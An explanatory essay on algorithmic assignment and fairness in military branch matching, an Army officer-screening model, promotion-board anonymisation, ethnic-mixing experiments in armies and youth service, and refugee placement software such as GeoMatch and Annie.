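Cadet 4 wanted aviation and cadet 6 wanted cyber, but both lost out only to people above them on the list. Economists say that a result like this has no "justified envy". *Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (Bó, Caspari and Khanna, 2026) notes that when everyone submits a full ranking, serial dictatorship is the only method that guarantees no justified envy without leaving wanted places empty. A cadet also gains nothing by lying about their preferences.

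From 2006 the army let cadets offer to serve extra years in return for higher priority at a branch, so as to keep officers for longer. At West Point, up to 25% of each branch's places were open to such offers, and for those places cadets who made an offer ranked ahead of all those who did not.

Suppose one of the two aviation places is open to offers of longer service, and cadet 4 makes one. Cadet 1 takes the ordinary place, cadet 4 moves ahead of cadet 3 for the other, and cadet 3 goes to the infantry instead. Cadets 5 and 6 get cyber. Cadet 4 might have preferred cyber with normal service to aviation with extra years, but cadet 6, who ranks lower, has that cyber place. Bó and colleagues call a procedure "visibly fair" if no breach of priority shows up in the preferences it collects. The army's procedure concealed such breaches because cadets could only rank the branches and mark where they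 would serve longer, not compare longer service in one branch with normal service in another.

For the class of 2020, the army also wanted to match talents to jobs. Each branch put cadets into a high, medium or low tier, and the merit list decided the order only within a tier. An offer of extra service now moved a cadet ahead only of others in the same tier. The army made this change in a hurry and kept the old form, and Greenberg and colleagues describe two problems that resulted. First, a cadet could have to serve extra years at a branch that would have taken them anyway. This had also happened under the 2006 version but was now nearly four times as common. Second, an offer could raise a cadet's priority even for ordinary places. In the example, if aviation put cadets 3 and 4 in the same tier, cadet 4 could overtake cadet 3 for a place that did not require extra service.

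Cadets therefore had to guess what others would offer and sometimes did better by hiding what they wanted. Surveys suggested this was damaging trust, and West Point's leaders decided to drop the procedure after a year.

The replacement, first used by the class of 2021, lets cadets rank combinations of branch and length of service. Cadet 4 can put aviation with normal service first, cyber with normal service second and aviation with extra years third. Each cadet offers their first choice to the relevant branch, which provisionally keeps the best offers it has received so far. Cadets who are turned down offer their next choice, and this continues until nobody has an offer left to make. With that ranking, cadet 4 gets cyber and cadet 3 keeps aviation. If cadet 4 had ranked aviation with extra years above cyber, they would have taken cadet 3's place. Greenberg and colleagues expressed the army's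 aims as formal conditions and proved that only this procedure met all of them. ROTC also adopted it.

In 2021 the army also gave more weight to offers of extra service. It opened 35% of West Point places to these offers and let medium-tier cadets who made one move ahead of high-tier cadets.

### Race and the merit list

The redesign made the procedure more honest but deliberately took the merit list and the tiers as given. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) advocates repairing only the parts of an institution that defeat its aims. Whether the ranking favours one racial group is a separate question, and a procedure that follows the ranking faithfully will pass on any skew in it.

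Suppose cadets 1 to 3 in the example belong to group A and cadets 4 to 6 to group B. Under the plain merit list, both aviation places go to A, both cyber places go to B, and the infantry gets one cadet from each. If B's cadets rank lower because they attended weaker schools, their schooling has affected which careers they get. The academy could change this by giving less weight to academic scores and more to physical or military ones, so the choice of weights matters as much as the matching algorithm. The tiers could also skew assignments, because each branch decides which cadets it considers suitable.

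Preferences can separate groups even when their scores are equal. A RAND study of ROTC cadets by Nelson Lim and colleagues, *Officer Classification and the Future of Diversity Among Senior Military Leaders* (2009), linked the shortage of minority officers in combat branches largely to what cadets chose. Those choices may depend on family advice, the officers cadets have met and the skills that seem useful in civilian life. In India's elite administrative service, preferences helped sort officers by region. Bó and colleagues report that the service used to post officers mainly by exam rank and preference, and that many ended up in or near their home regions. Since 2017, officers have had to rank states separately within five zones, which spreads them more evenly.

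A US Army officer's branch affects their career for decades. The Military Leadership Diversity Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that most generals and admirals came from combat and other operational fields, where minority officers were underrepresented. Recent figures on race by branch would show whether the 2021 redesign changed this, but the economists' work covers incentives, retention and talent, and does not compare racial groups.

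### An algorithm that screens officers for command

Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the Army Human Resources Command's innovation team, linked officers' branch to their later selection in an interview for DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations*. She said that women and minority officers had weaker files on average than white men, but that many of those men were in armour, infantry and other prestigious command posts. The team did not yet know how much of the gap came from branch and wanted to study it.

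The team had just automated a decision that depends on those files. Each year the army invites its strongest eligible officers to an assessment programme for battalion command, usually a post for lieutenant colonels. Senior officers used to travel to Fort Knox to score every file by hand, and the list of invitations took up to eight weeks to produce. For the 2025 selection, an algorithm called AutoCSL produced the list in under 18 hours. The team ran the algorithm on a Thursday night, the branches checked the results on Friday morning, and a general had the approved list by early afternoon.

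AutoCSL is a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. It uses three parts of each evaluation report: a short text by a senior officer, that officer's rating and another supervisor's rating. Raters may put at most 49% of the people they rate in the top category. The team trained AutoCSL on about 300,000 past evaluations and chose a fairly simple type of model so they could see why it gave a particular score. They did not use race, gender or branch as inputs, but kept that data to check the results for bias.

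The model scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of the human score. This is a good result if the aim is to save time, but it measures agreement with earlier reviewers. If those reviewers undervalued Black officers, a model that matched their scores perfectly would undervalue them too. The overall rate also does not show whether the remaining 3.6% are scattered at random or fall mostly on one group.

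Major General Hope Rampy, the head of the army's Human Resources Command, said that one year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers because of the wording typical of evaluations in certain branches, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process*. Staff had to invite more than 30 officers by hand. The version that DefenseScoop described did not use branch as an input, so the text of the evaluations had probably acted as a proxy for it. Race could affect the results in the same way if raters describe Black and white officers differently.

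The army found this mistake because people who knew the missing officers looked at the list. MeriTalk reported that after retraining, the number of officers wrongly excluded fell to fewer than five a year. That count covers only officers whom somebody noticed and put forward, so it would miss anyone without a well-placed supporter. The army could find such cases only by having people score a random sample of the files that the model rejected.

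The team examined cases where the model's assessment differed from a reviewer's and found that in some, the reviewer had missed something or been unusually harsh. In others, a badly written evaluation had hurt a good officer, and Saling thought the model's assessment was sometimes fairer.

### The pilot for sergeants

In October 2025 officials announced a pilot that applies similar methods to the promotion of sergeants and other non-commissioned officers. Promotion boards must score thousands of soldiers on merit, including many with no realistic chance of promotion. The software checks whether soldiers have the required schooling and experience and scores their evaluation reports, so that the board can spend its time on stronger candidates. Board members can override the software.

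Colonel Tom Malejko, the command's chief talent analytics officer, said the developers had made sure that the race or ethnicity a name suggests would not affect the score. The software also ignores branch and rank, which Malejko said may correlate with scores. The military intelligence case illustrates why ignoring a field may not be enough.

The army said it would need new authority from Congress before using the software on officer promotion boards, which face stricter rules than invitations to an assessment. It is unclear whether Congress has given that authority or whether the pilot has become routine.

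If a screen of this kind is biased, it could do more harm than the final selection, because the board may never look closely at the soldiers the software removes. It would be useful to know how many soldiers are screened out, by race and branch, and how often boards bring someone back.

### Removing names and photographs

Before these algorithms, the Pentagon considered hiding race and gender from human boards. It banned photographs from promotion files in 2020 and asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, whether it should remove names and pronouns too. The institute advised against it (Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues, *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards*, 2024).

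The researchers spoke to 131 people who had served on boards or helped to run them, and analysed officer promotions in three ways. They first studied past changes that had hidden some information from boards. The Air Force removed a marker of minority status in June 2002, the Navy removed photographs in 2005 and again in 2016, and the Army removed them in August 2020. The researchers compared how promotion rates changed for minority officers and for others, a method called difference-in-differences. If boards had been marking minority officers down because of the photograph or marker, the gap should have narrowed, but the researchers found no significant effect.

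The researchers next tested whether boards promoted minority officers less often if their names strongly suggested their ethnic group, as a biased board should. The boards did promote these officers less often, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for race, rank, year, career field and the socio-economic status of the officer's home area. In the third test, they checked whether removing photographs had helped minority officers with white-sounding names more than the rest, since the boards could no longer tell that they belonged to a minority. Again they found no significant difference.

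These results make a large bias in the boards less likely, though they don't exclude a small one. The Army's change was very recent when the study began. The name test could also miss even a strong bias, because a board that could already tell an officer's race from a photograph would learn nothing more about it from the name. No service had ever removed names, so the researchers had to judge the likely effect from smaller changes.

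Evidence from elsewhere on hiding candidates' identities is mixed. Eliezer and colleagues describe an army experiment in which mock boards rated several hundred files with and without a photograph. Board members gave slightly higher scores to candidates of their own race, but only when they could see the photograph. In three studies of job applications in Europe and Australia, however, minority candidates did worse when their applications were anonymous, possibly because some employers had been trying to help them. Some of the military staff the institute interviewed gave the same reason for keeping names.

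Most of those interviewed thought the real problem arose earlier, in assignments and performance evaluations. A RAND study of the Air Force is consistent with this view, since it found no racial or gender difference in 93% of comparisons between officers with similar records. But if the records themselves are unfair, such a comparison can't show that the board's decisions are fair. If a Black officer never got the post that would have strengthened their record, the board can treat two equal files equally and still pass on the earlier disadvantage.

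The institute also considered it impractical to remove names and pronouns, because staff would have had to edit millions of records by hand. That objection is weaker now that language models can do this cheaply. But career histories would still contain clues, and candidates can reveal their names by signing letters to the board.

### Three principles and the arithmetic between them

All these disputes depend on what a fair result would be. Cabreros and colleagues, the RAND researchers, matched each of the US military's three equity principles to a formal measure:

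- Careers should be free of discrimination. The matching measure is fairness through unawareness, meaning that the model does not use the protected attribute.
- Placement and promotion should depend on merit. The matching measure is an equal true positive rate, meaning that qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their group.
- The forces should represent the country. The matching measure is statistical parity, meaning that the same share of each group is selected.

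The last two are measures of group fairness, because they compare outcomes between groups. They conflict whenever the groups have different numbers of qualified members. Suppose 80 places are available and each group has 100 candidates, of whom 50 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. The table compares four ways to fill the places.

| Method | Selected from A | Selected from B | Qualified people selected, A and B |
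|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 50 qualified | 30 qualified | 100% and 100% |
| 40 from each group, best first | 40 qualified | 30 qualified, 10 unqualified | 80% and 100% |
| 40 from each, with equal chances for the qualified | 40 qualified | 24 qualified, 16 unqualified | 80% and 80% |
| Lottery (average result) | 20 qualified, 20 unqualified | 12 qualified, 28 unqualified | 40% and 40% |

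The perfect selector gives every qualified person a place but picks 50% of A and 30% of B, so it fails on representation. Taking 40 people from each group achieves parity, but it rejects 10 qualified people from A and accepts 10 unqualified people from B. The third method satisfies both group measures, but it rejects 16 qualified people and accepts 16 unqualified ones.

The pattern follows from the formula for a group's selection rate, tq + f(1 − q), where q is the share of the group that is qualified, t is the chance that the method selects a qualified person, and f is the chance that it selects an unqualified one. If t and f are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (t − f) times the difference in q. The perfect selector here has t = 1 and f = 0, so the gap is the full 20 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or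 if t equals f, meaning the method cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones.

A lottery ignores group membership, gives qualified people equal chances and selects equal shares of each group, so on average it passes all three tests while filling 48 of the 80 places with unqualified people. A lottery is acceptable for choosing which healthy 20-year-olds to call up, but not for choosing battalion commanders. This example suggests that an equal true positive rate captures only part of what people mean by merit, since a method can have equal rates across groups and still select few qualified people.

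The first principle causes a further difficulty because taking exactly 40 from each group normally requires an organisation to look at group membership, for instance to set a lower passing score for B. RAND's software, the Algorithmic Equity Tool, lets developers set a separate threshold for each racial group after a model has produced its scores, or alter the training data beforehand to weaken the influence of race. It also shows how much each change reduces accuracy. Cabreros and colleagues demonstrated it on a hypothetical model that scores candidates for promotion from their performance reviews. They concluded that the Pentagon could not fully satisfy all three principles at once and would have to set priorities, and that its policies were too vague for a programmer to follow.

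The arithmetic also depends on the counts of qualified people, 50 and 30, being correct. In practice these would come from evaluations, test scores or past promotions. If raters underestimate group B, its true number might be 40 rather than 30, and a selector that appeared to make no errors would be rejecting 10 qualified people. No fairness measure can detect this from the same records.

### Auditable models and the policy change since 2025

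RAND argues for using models because people can inspect and adjust them, and because they may reduce subjective bias. The command algorithm offers some support, since the army could rerun it, trace the absence of intelligence officers to the wording of their evaluations, and retrain it. If a panel of colonels had disliked the same wording, the army would have found the bias harder to diagnose and could not have rerun the panel.

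But human decisions can also be audited, as Cabreros and colleagues acknowledge and the institute's study of promotion boards shows. A model also applies the same mistake to everyone, while the members of a board may have different prejudices. Outsiders could not audit AutoCSL for bias using the army's published account, which gives its speed and accuracy but no selection rates by race. The case for a model is strongest where its scores replace a rushed first reading of thousands of files, people still examine a sample of the rejected ones, and outsiders can see the results for each group.

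Representation, one of RAND's three principles, is no longer an official aim of American military policy. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring America's Fighting Force*, that abolished the military's diversity offices and prohibited preferences based on race or sex. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then banned goals for the racial, ethnic or sex composition of units, academy admissions and career fields. A rule that selected equal shares of each group, or set a separate passing score for each, would very probably break the new policy.

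This settles the conflict between the principles on paper, in favour of unawareness and merit. The army still needs racial data to check whether qualified Black and white soldiers have equal chances. Another order, issued in April 2025, told federal agencies to rely as little as possible on disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. The order did not forbid the army to measure those results, but it weakened the legal pressure to do so.

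The army's emphasis has also changed. The developers of the command algorithm said they kept data on race so they could check the results. Two years later, officials presenting the sergeants' pilot stressed that the software ignores race. The army may well still run the checks, and under the new policy they would be its main way to discover whether a supposedly colour-blind score had disadvantaged one group.

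## Experiments on mixing ethnic and regional groups by assignment

Whether sorting conscripts by ethnic group entrenches division depends partly on whether serving together changes how people regard each other. Researchers have studied this in armies, a military academy and a national youth service, mostly by comparing people assigned by chance to different rooms, squadrons or regions. Mixing usually improved some attitudes slightly and left others unchanged. In Nigeria it also strengthened people's pride in their own ethnic group.

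### The contact hypothesis

Most of these studies test the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Allport argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice if the people involved have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have an authority's support. Later researchers added a fifth condition, the chance to become friends. Barracks meet these conditions unusually well because privates hold the same rank, work on the same tasks and answer to officers who insist on unity.

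Allport also warned that superficial contact could reinforce prejudice. In a 2014 study by the political scientist Ryan Enos, for example, commuters near Boston became more hostile to immigration after pairs of Spanish speakers started waiting on their station platforms. Even close contact can increase prejudice, according to social identity theory, because people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to, and meeting outsiders can make them more aware of the differences. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed 27 randomised experiments in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019). Contact typically reduced prejudice, but the effects were much weaker for ethnic and racial prejudice than for other kinds.

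Ordinary surveys are a poor test of the hypothesis, because tolerant people are more likely to make friends in other groups. In *Does personal contact with ethnic minorities affect anti-immigrant sentiments?* (Finseraas and Kotsadam, 2017), Norwegian recruits who had more minority friends at school gave friendlier answers to three questions about immigrants. But when the army assigned recruits to rooms at random, sharing with a minority soldier improved the answers to only one of the three.

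### Roommates and squadrons

The recruits in that experiment joined the Norwegian army's North Brigade in August 2014. The researchers gave personnel officers a spreadsheet that randomly assigned soldiers to rooms within each platoon, but only three battalions, about half the intake, used it. Most rooms held six people. During eight weeks of basic training on remote bases, the recruits spent nearly all their time with their roommates and platoon. Of the 577 recruits who answered surveys both before and after, 27 had at least one parent from Africa, Asia, Oceania or South America, and 116 shared a room with at least one such soldier.

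Recruits with a minority roommate disagreed more strongly that immigrants have a poorer work ethic than Norwegians, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary between people). Their views did not measurably change on whether immigrants should have equal rights to welfare payments, or on whether immigration makes Norway a better place to live. One possible reason is that they had seen their roommates work, which taught them little about welfare policy. Asking three questions makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. After a correction for this, the work-ethic result was significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard.

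Finseraas, Hanson and colleagues (2019), in *Trust, Ethnic Diversity, and Personal Contact*, repeated the room assignment with the next year's intake and measured behaviour instead of opinions. At the end of basic training, 592 soldiers played a game in which each had 100 kroner, about 12 dollars, and chose how much to send to a stranger. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the stranger decided how much to return, so sending more suggested greater trust. Half the soldiers played with a student called Morten, a typical Norwegian name, and half with one called Ali. The stakes were low because the researchers paid out for only one soldier per session.

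Soldiers with a minority roommate sent Ali about 10 kroner more than other soldiers did, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, but only 51 of them played with Ali, and this result too was significant only at the 10% level. Soldiers in all-majority rooms sent Ali and Morten almost the same amount, 70 and 71 kroner on average, so they showed no general distrust of Ali that contact could reduce.

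The extra trust came mainly from soldiers who already held liberal views on immigration. In this group, those with a minority roommate sent Ali 23 kroner more than those without one. Among the other soldiers, the difference was about 4 kroner. If the pattern is real, mixing has the least effect on the people whose prejudice is most worrying. But the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and in the 2014 intake, recruits' initial views had made no difference.

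In *The Impact of College Diversity on Behavior Toward Minorities*, Carrell, Hoekstra and West studied whom cadets at the US Air Force Academy choose to live with. An algorithm places about 30 first-year cadets in each squadron, spreading women, ethnic minorities and recruited athletes evenly and otherwise assigning cadets at random. After a year, the academy usually moves everyone to a new squadron, where they choose new roommates. The researchers followed 2,602 white men, leaving out those who could have chosen as a roommate a Black cadet they already knew from their first squadron.

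In their new squadrons, 6.7% of these men roomed with a Black cadet. Overall, the rate was not significantly higher among men who had had more Black cadets in their first squadron. Among men from states with few Black residents, each additional Black cadet in the first squadron seemed to raise the rate by about 2 percentage points.

The clearer result was that the rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, nearly a quarter of its usual level, when the Black cadets whom the white men had met in their first year had school records one standard deviation better on average. Black cadets in the top and middle thirds for school performance seemed to raise the rate, while those in the bottom third had no significant effect. Academic ability alone is unlikely to explain this, because neither the Black cadets' admission test scores nor the college grades the researchers predicted for them made a difference.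 Carrell and colleagues suggest that school performance may reflect traits such as perseverance.

Squadrons had, on average, fewer than two Black first-year cadets. White cadets therefore seem to have judged a whole group by one or two people, which puts an unfair burden on those people. The Norwegian evidence on this point is mixed. In 2015 only roommates with good school grades increased soldiers' trust in Ali, but in 2014 roommates' ability scores made no clear difference.

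The academy study found an effect that lasted into the following year, but the Norwegian studies of ethnicity ended with basic training. Another experiment in the same army suggests that such effects can fade quickly. For *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?* (2021), Gordon Dahl, Andreas Kotsadam and Dan-Olof Rooth randomly placed women in some squads and not others. Men who had lived and worked with women for eight weeks held more egalitarian views, but six months later they no longer differed from the other men.

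### Serving in another region

In Spain, assigning conscripts to regions by lottery had small effects that lasted for decades. Until 1991, every province held an annual public lottery to decide where its conscripts would serve, and about a third of conscripts stayed in their home region. Bagues and Roth (2023), in *Interregional Contact and the Formation of a Shared Identity*, surveyed 3,231 men who had entered the lottery. Their average age was 59, and about 97% said they had served where the lottery sent them.

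Men the lottery sent to another region felt slightly more sympathy for the people there, by 0.067 standard deviations. That would be about an eighth of a point on the survey's scale from 0 to 10 if a standard deviation were two points. The men also rated them as marginally more honest, but their sympathy for the rest of Spain did not rise significantly.

Serving away from home made men identify more with Spain only if they came from regions with strong regional nationalism (the Basque Country, Navarre, Catalonia, Galicia and the Balearic Islands). It had no such effect on average across all men. Among men from the five regions, the increase was 0.22 standard deviations, as if one man in five had moved up one step on a five-step scale. This is about a quarter of the gap in Spanish identity between these regions and the rest of the country. Whether the increase is a benefit depends on one's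 politics, since a Catalan nationalist might call it assimilation. Serving away had little effect on men's votes or on their views about a Catalan independence referendum.

The researchers had not planned to compare nationalist regions with others, but the result held when they defined those regions differently. In 2021, Julio Cáceres-Delpiano and colleagues used a separate survey and also found that serving elsewhere strengthened Spanish identity. Their estimates were larger but less precise, partly because that survey did not record where each man had served.

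Nigeria's National Youth Service Corps sends graduates to do a year of civilian work, often far from home. The government founded it in 1973, three years after a civil war ended, to bring the country's ethnic groups closer together. *Does Exposure to Other Ethnic Regions Promote National Integration?* (Okunogbe, 2024) compares graduates posted at random to states where another ethnic group is the majority with graduates who served in their own ethnic region. The main analysis covers 582 Yoruba graduates, whose ethnic group comes mainly from the south-west.

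Seven years later, the graduates who had served among another group were five times more likely to live elsewhere in the country. They had more romantic relationships with people from other ethnic groups and greater national pride, but were also prouder of their own ethnic group. In an earlier version of the paper, Okunogbe (2018) reported that they had warmer views of their own group but not of others, and were more likely to have only people from their own group as their closest friends.

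The posting therefore strengthened both national and ethnic loyalty, as one might expect from both theories. Some of the effect may also come from the years graduates spent in other regions after their service, whereas most conscripts in Spain went home.

Such postings can be dangerous. After Nigeria's presidential election in 2011, rioters in the north killed several corps members, some of whom had worked as election staff.

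### Mixed and unequal armies in wartime

Unlike the Norwegian recruits, soldiers in Burundi had recently fought each other in a civil war. From 1993 to 2005, a Tutsi-dominated army fought rebels who were mainly Hutu. The peace settlement merged the two sides into a new army in which neither ethnic group could hold more than half the posts.

Samii (2013), in *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?*, tested the fear that such quotas intensify or "freeze" ethnic identities. Samii interviewed soldiers of the old government army in 2007 and compared those serving in the new army with those who had been demobilised. To separate the effect of mixing from soldiers' own choices, Samii used the army's retirement ages, which had pushed some men out while others of nearly the same age stayed. Service in the mixed army reduced prejudice and did not appear to make ethnicity more important to soldiers.

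This comparison is less reliable than a lottery because the men who stayed also kept a military job and salary, while the others had to start a civilian life. That difference could itself affect how they felt about former enemies. The study also does not show how former rebels reacted. Better relations between soldiers did not protect the army from politics. After a failed coup in 2015, human rights organisations reported arrests and killings of officers from the old government army, many of them Tutsi.

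In *Divided Armies* (2020), the political scientist Jason Lyall used data from 250 conventional wars since 1800 to study how armies fight when the state treats their ethnic groups unequally. Lyall gave each group in an army a score of 0 if the state fully included it, 0.5 if the state discriminated against it and 1 if the state violently repressed it. An army's inequality is the average of these scores, weighted by each group's share of the soldiers. For example, an army with 60% of its soldiers from an included group, 30% from a group facing discrimination and 10% from a repressed group would score 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25.

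Armies that were more unequal tended to lose more soldiers relative to the enemy and to suffer more mass desertion and defection. They were also more likely to post troops behind their own lines to stop soldiers from fleeing, by force if necessary. Lyall argues that people from mistreated groups have less reason to fight for the state and find it easier to organise an escape together.

Lyall compared similar armies to rule out other explanations, but states that mistreat minorities may still differ in other ways that affect how they fight. His measure also reflects how a state treats its ethnic groups, not whether they serve together. An army with mixed units would score badly if the state repressed one group, and keeping groups in separate units would not rule out a 0, the best score, if the state fully included all of them.

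Some evidence favours keeping similar soldiers together. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found in *Cowards and Heroes* (2003) that Union soldiers in the American Civil War were less likely to desert if the men in their company were similar in birthplace, age and occupation. They may have felt more loyal to such comrades, or more afraid that people at home would hear about a desertion. A commander could reasonably worry that mixing units would weaken this loyalty. But Samii found that Burundi's new army was cohesive despite the war that preceded it, so soldiers can form a cohesive army without a common origin.

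### Whether separation does harm

Most of these results suggest that mixing helps, but they don't establish that separation does harm. An experiment measures the difference between mixed and separated groups, and the same difference can arise in several ways. The table shows three, using invented scores from 0 to 100 for how warmly conscripts regard another ethnic group.

| What happens | Before service | After a mixed unit | After a separate unit | Difference afterwards |
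|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing helps | 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Separation harms | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Both | 50 | 55 | 45 | 10 |

A researcher who surveyed these conscripts only after their service would find the same 10-point gap in all three cases. Surveying them beforehand as well would help, but army life itself or events in the news can also change attitudes, so a third group that didn't serve at all is useful.

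Bagues and Roth could compare conscripts with men who had never served, because in some years the lottery exempted men whom the army had no room for. Among men from the nationalist regions, those who had served at home identified with Spain about as much as those who had never served. The estimated difference was −0.06 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.33 either way, so serving at home could still have done moderate harm or good.

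The men who served at home also mixed with men from other regions, since on average only about 35% of their fellow conscripts came from their own. In Norway, recruits in all-majority rooms could still train with minority soldiers from other rooms in their platoon. Neither comparison group resembles an army that sends one ethnic group to the infantry and another to technical posts. Such an army would also violate Allport's condition of equal status, so its effects might be worse than those of a room that happens to contain no minority soldier.

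A civilian experiment provides more direct evidence of harm. Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren randomly assigned 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots, to mixed computer classes, single-religion computer classes or no class. In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (2018), they reported that 16 weeks of mixed classes did not change prejudice. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes, but this was because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination relative to no class, as in the second row of the table.

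Rivalry between separate units could worsen relations between groups. The economist Matt Lowe randomly assigned Indian men to cricket teams and reported in *Types of Contact* (2021) that playing alongside men from other castes led to more cross-caste friendships, while playing against them generally reduced cross-caste interaction.

Separation can also harm people without changing anyone's attitudes, for instance if one group's units suffer most of the casualties. Researchers need records of postings and deaths, rather than surveys of prejudice, to detect this harm.

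### Mixing through an assignment system

None of these studies tested assignment by AI. The Norwegian researchers used a spreadsheet, the US academy used an algorithm with fixed rules, and Spanish officials drew numbered balls from a cage. The method of assignment would probably make little difference to how soldiers who live together influence each other. But they might react differently if they believed software had grouped them by ethnicity, and a system that predicted who would get on well could produce different results from a random draw.

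An army that wants the benefits of contact has to consider who shares a room. In the Norwegian experiment of 2014, having a minority soldier in the same platoon but a different room had no detectable effect on recruits' attitudes. Kazakhstan's software makes recommendations at the level of military branches. A ministry could balance ethnic groups perfectly across branches and still have only one group in each barracks room.

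A lottery mixes large units well but small ones poorly. If 5% of soldiers belong to a minority, a majority soldier with five randomly chosen roommates has about a 23% chance of having at least one minority roommate (1 − 0.95⁵). If 20% do, the chance is about 67%. To mix as many rooms as possible, an army would have to keep records of soldiers' ethnicity and use ethnicity in the assignment, as the US academy's algorithm did. Even then, if 50 of 1,000 soldiers belonged to a minority, at most 50 of the roughly 167 six-person rooms could be mixed, with one minority soldier in each.

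Mixing could leave minority soldiers lonely, or in danger in an army with hazing. The Norwegian and American studies measured only how majority soldiers and white cadets responded, so they do not show whether mixing was good for the minority. An army that tries it should survey both groups and check complaints of abuse, since a small improvement in the majority's opinions would not justify exposing minority soldiers to violence.

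In 1992 Spain replaced its lottery with a computer system that considered conscripts' preferences. Such a system will reduce mixing if most conscripts want to stay near home, unless the army limits how many people from one region can join each unit.

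## Refugee placement by algorithm

Refugee agencies, like the officials who ran Spain's draft lottery, assign people to regions with limited places. Two systems, GeoMatch and Annie, recommend the placements that should help the most refugees find work. In a randomised trial in Switzerland, GeoMatch raised employment modestly. Software that uses people's origin to predict employment can also influence where ethnic communities grow.

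Switzerland divides asylum cases among its 26 cantons roughly in proportion to population. It also distributes several nationality groups separately, in the same proportions. In the United States, the government gives each resettlement agency a batch of refugees every week, and the agency places them with local affiliates, which have yearly limits. Some families have to go to a particular place because of relatives or medical needs. Officers can send the others, known as free cases, anywhere with room, but they usually know little about where each family would do best.

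### Who uses the two systems

The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, built the placement program GeoMatch. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* that the Swiss migration authority was the first government agency to adopt such a method, and that the Netherlands, the United States and Canada have also piloted it. In 2018 the American agency HIAS began using another program, Annie Moore, or Annie, named after the first immigrant to pass through Ellis Island. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), who are among its developers, describe its placement method in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*.

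Neither system can be used much in the United States now, because refugee admissions remain "largely suspended", according to the International Rescue Committee. The State Department ended its placement grants to GeoMatch's American partner, Global Refuge (2025), in February 2025. The government later capped admissions at 7,500, the lowest in the programme's 45 years, and gave priority to Afrikaners from South Africa, according to Welcome.US in *Latest changes to refugee admissions and the Welcome Corps*. Ethnicity therefore affects who enters the country, before any software recommends where they should live.

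*Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, listed the tool as in development. The Dutch reception agency moved to a trial in 2025. The entry is in the register's category for "impactful algorithms", not the one for high-risk AI, which under the EU AI Act includes some migration systems. The published Swiss results cover placements up to June 2023, and it is unclear whether the Swiss authority still uses the tool.

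### Prediction followed by optimisation

Both systems work in two steps. First, a machine-learning model estimates each refugee's chance of finding work in each place, using records of people who went there earlier. Typical inputs are age, sex, education, language skills, family size and country of origin. The Swiss version used gender, age, marital status, family size, arrival date, nationality and native language, but had no data on education, work experience or knowledge of the local language.

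An optimiser then chooses the placements. Let p(i,j) be the predicted chance of work for family i in region j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if the family goes there and 0 if it doesn't. The optimiser maximises the sum of p(i,j)x(i,j) over all families and regions. Each family must get exactly one region, so its x values add up to 1. The x values for a region must add up to no more than its capacity.

In this invented example, three families need homes. Northtown has one place and Southtown has two.

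| Family | Chance of work in Northtown | Chance of work in Southtown | Expected number of families in work if this one goes to Northtown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.05 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.00 |

The optimiser sends family 2 to Northtown, for a total of 1.25, compared with an average of 1.10 if the family were picked at random. Family 1 has the best chance of work in Northtown, but family 2 gains most from going there. Its chance rises by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for family 1 and 5 for family 3. All three would do better in Northtown, so even with the best total, two families end up in the town where their chances are lower.

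Agencies must also decide how to score a family with several adults. The Swiss authority averaged the adults' predictions, while other versions use the chance that at least one adult finds work. A couple might have chances of 80% and 0% in one town, and 50% each in another. Their average is higher in the second town (50% against 40%), but the chance that at least one of them works is higher in the first (80% against 75%, if their chances are independent). Scoring by the chance that at least one adult works could repeatedly send couples to places where only one of them is likely to get a job.

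Families arrive one after another, and officers must place each one before they know who comes next. If family 1 gets its best town, Northtown, that town is full when family 2 arrives. One solution is to subtract a penalty from the scores for towns with scarce places, based on who will probably need those places later. With a penalty of 0.20 for Northtown, family 1 scores 0.40 there and 0.50 in Southtown, so it goes to Southtown. Family 2 scores 0.30 in Northtown and 0.20 in Southtown, so it gets the Northtown place. Annie also accounts for likely later arrivals. In tests, Ahani and colleagues' method achieved over 98% of the employment possible with perfect knowledge of later arrivals, compared with under 90% for methods closer to sending each family to its best available place.

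The Swiss pilot used a rule that simulates future arrivals. Bansak and Paulson (2020) found in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* that this rule could leave some local offices overloaded at times and idle at others. A modified version spread arrivals almost evenly over time and lowered predicted employment only slightly.

### Predicted and measured gains

The first studies predicted large gains in employment. In 2018, GeoMatch's developers used their model to hypothetically reassign past refugees and estimated that employment would have risen from 15% to 26% in Switzerland and from about 34% to 47% in the United States.

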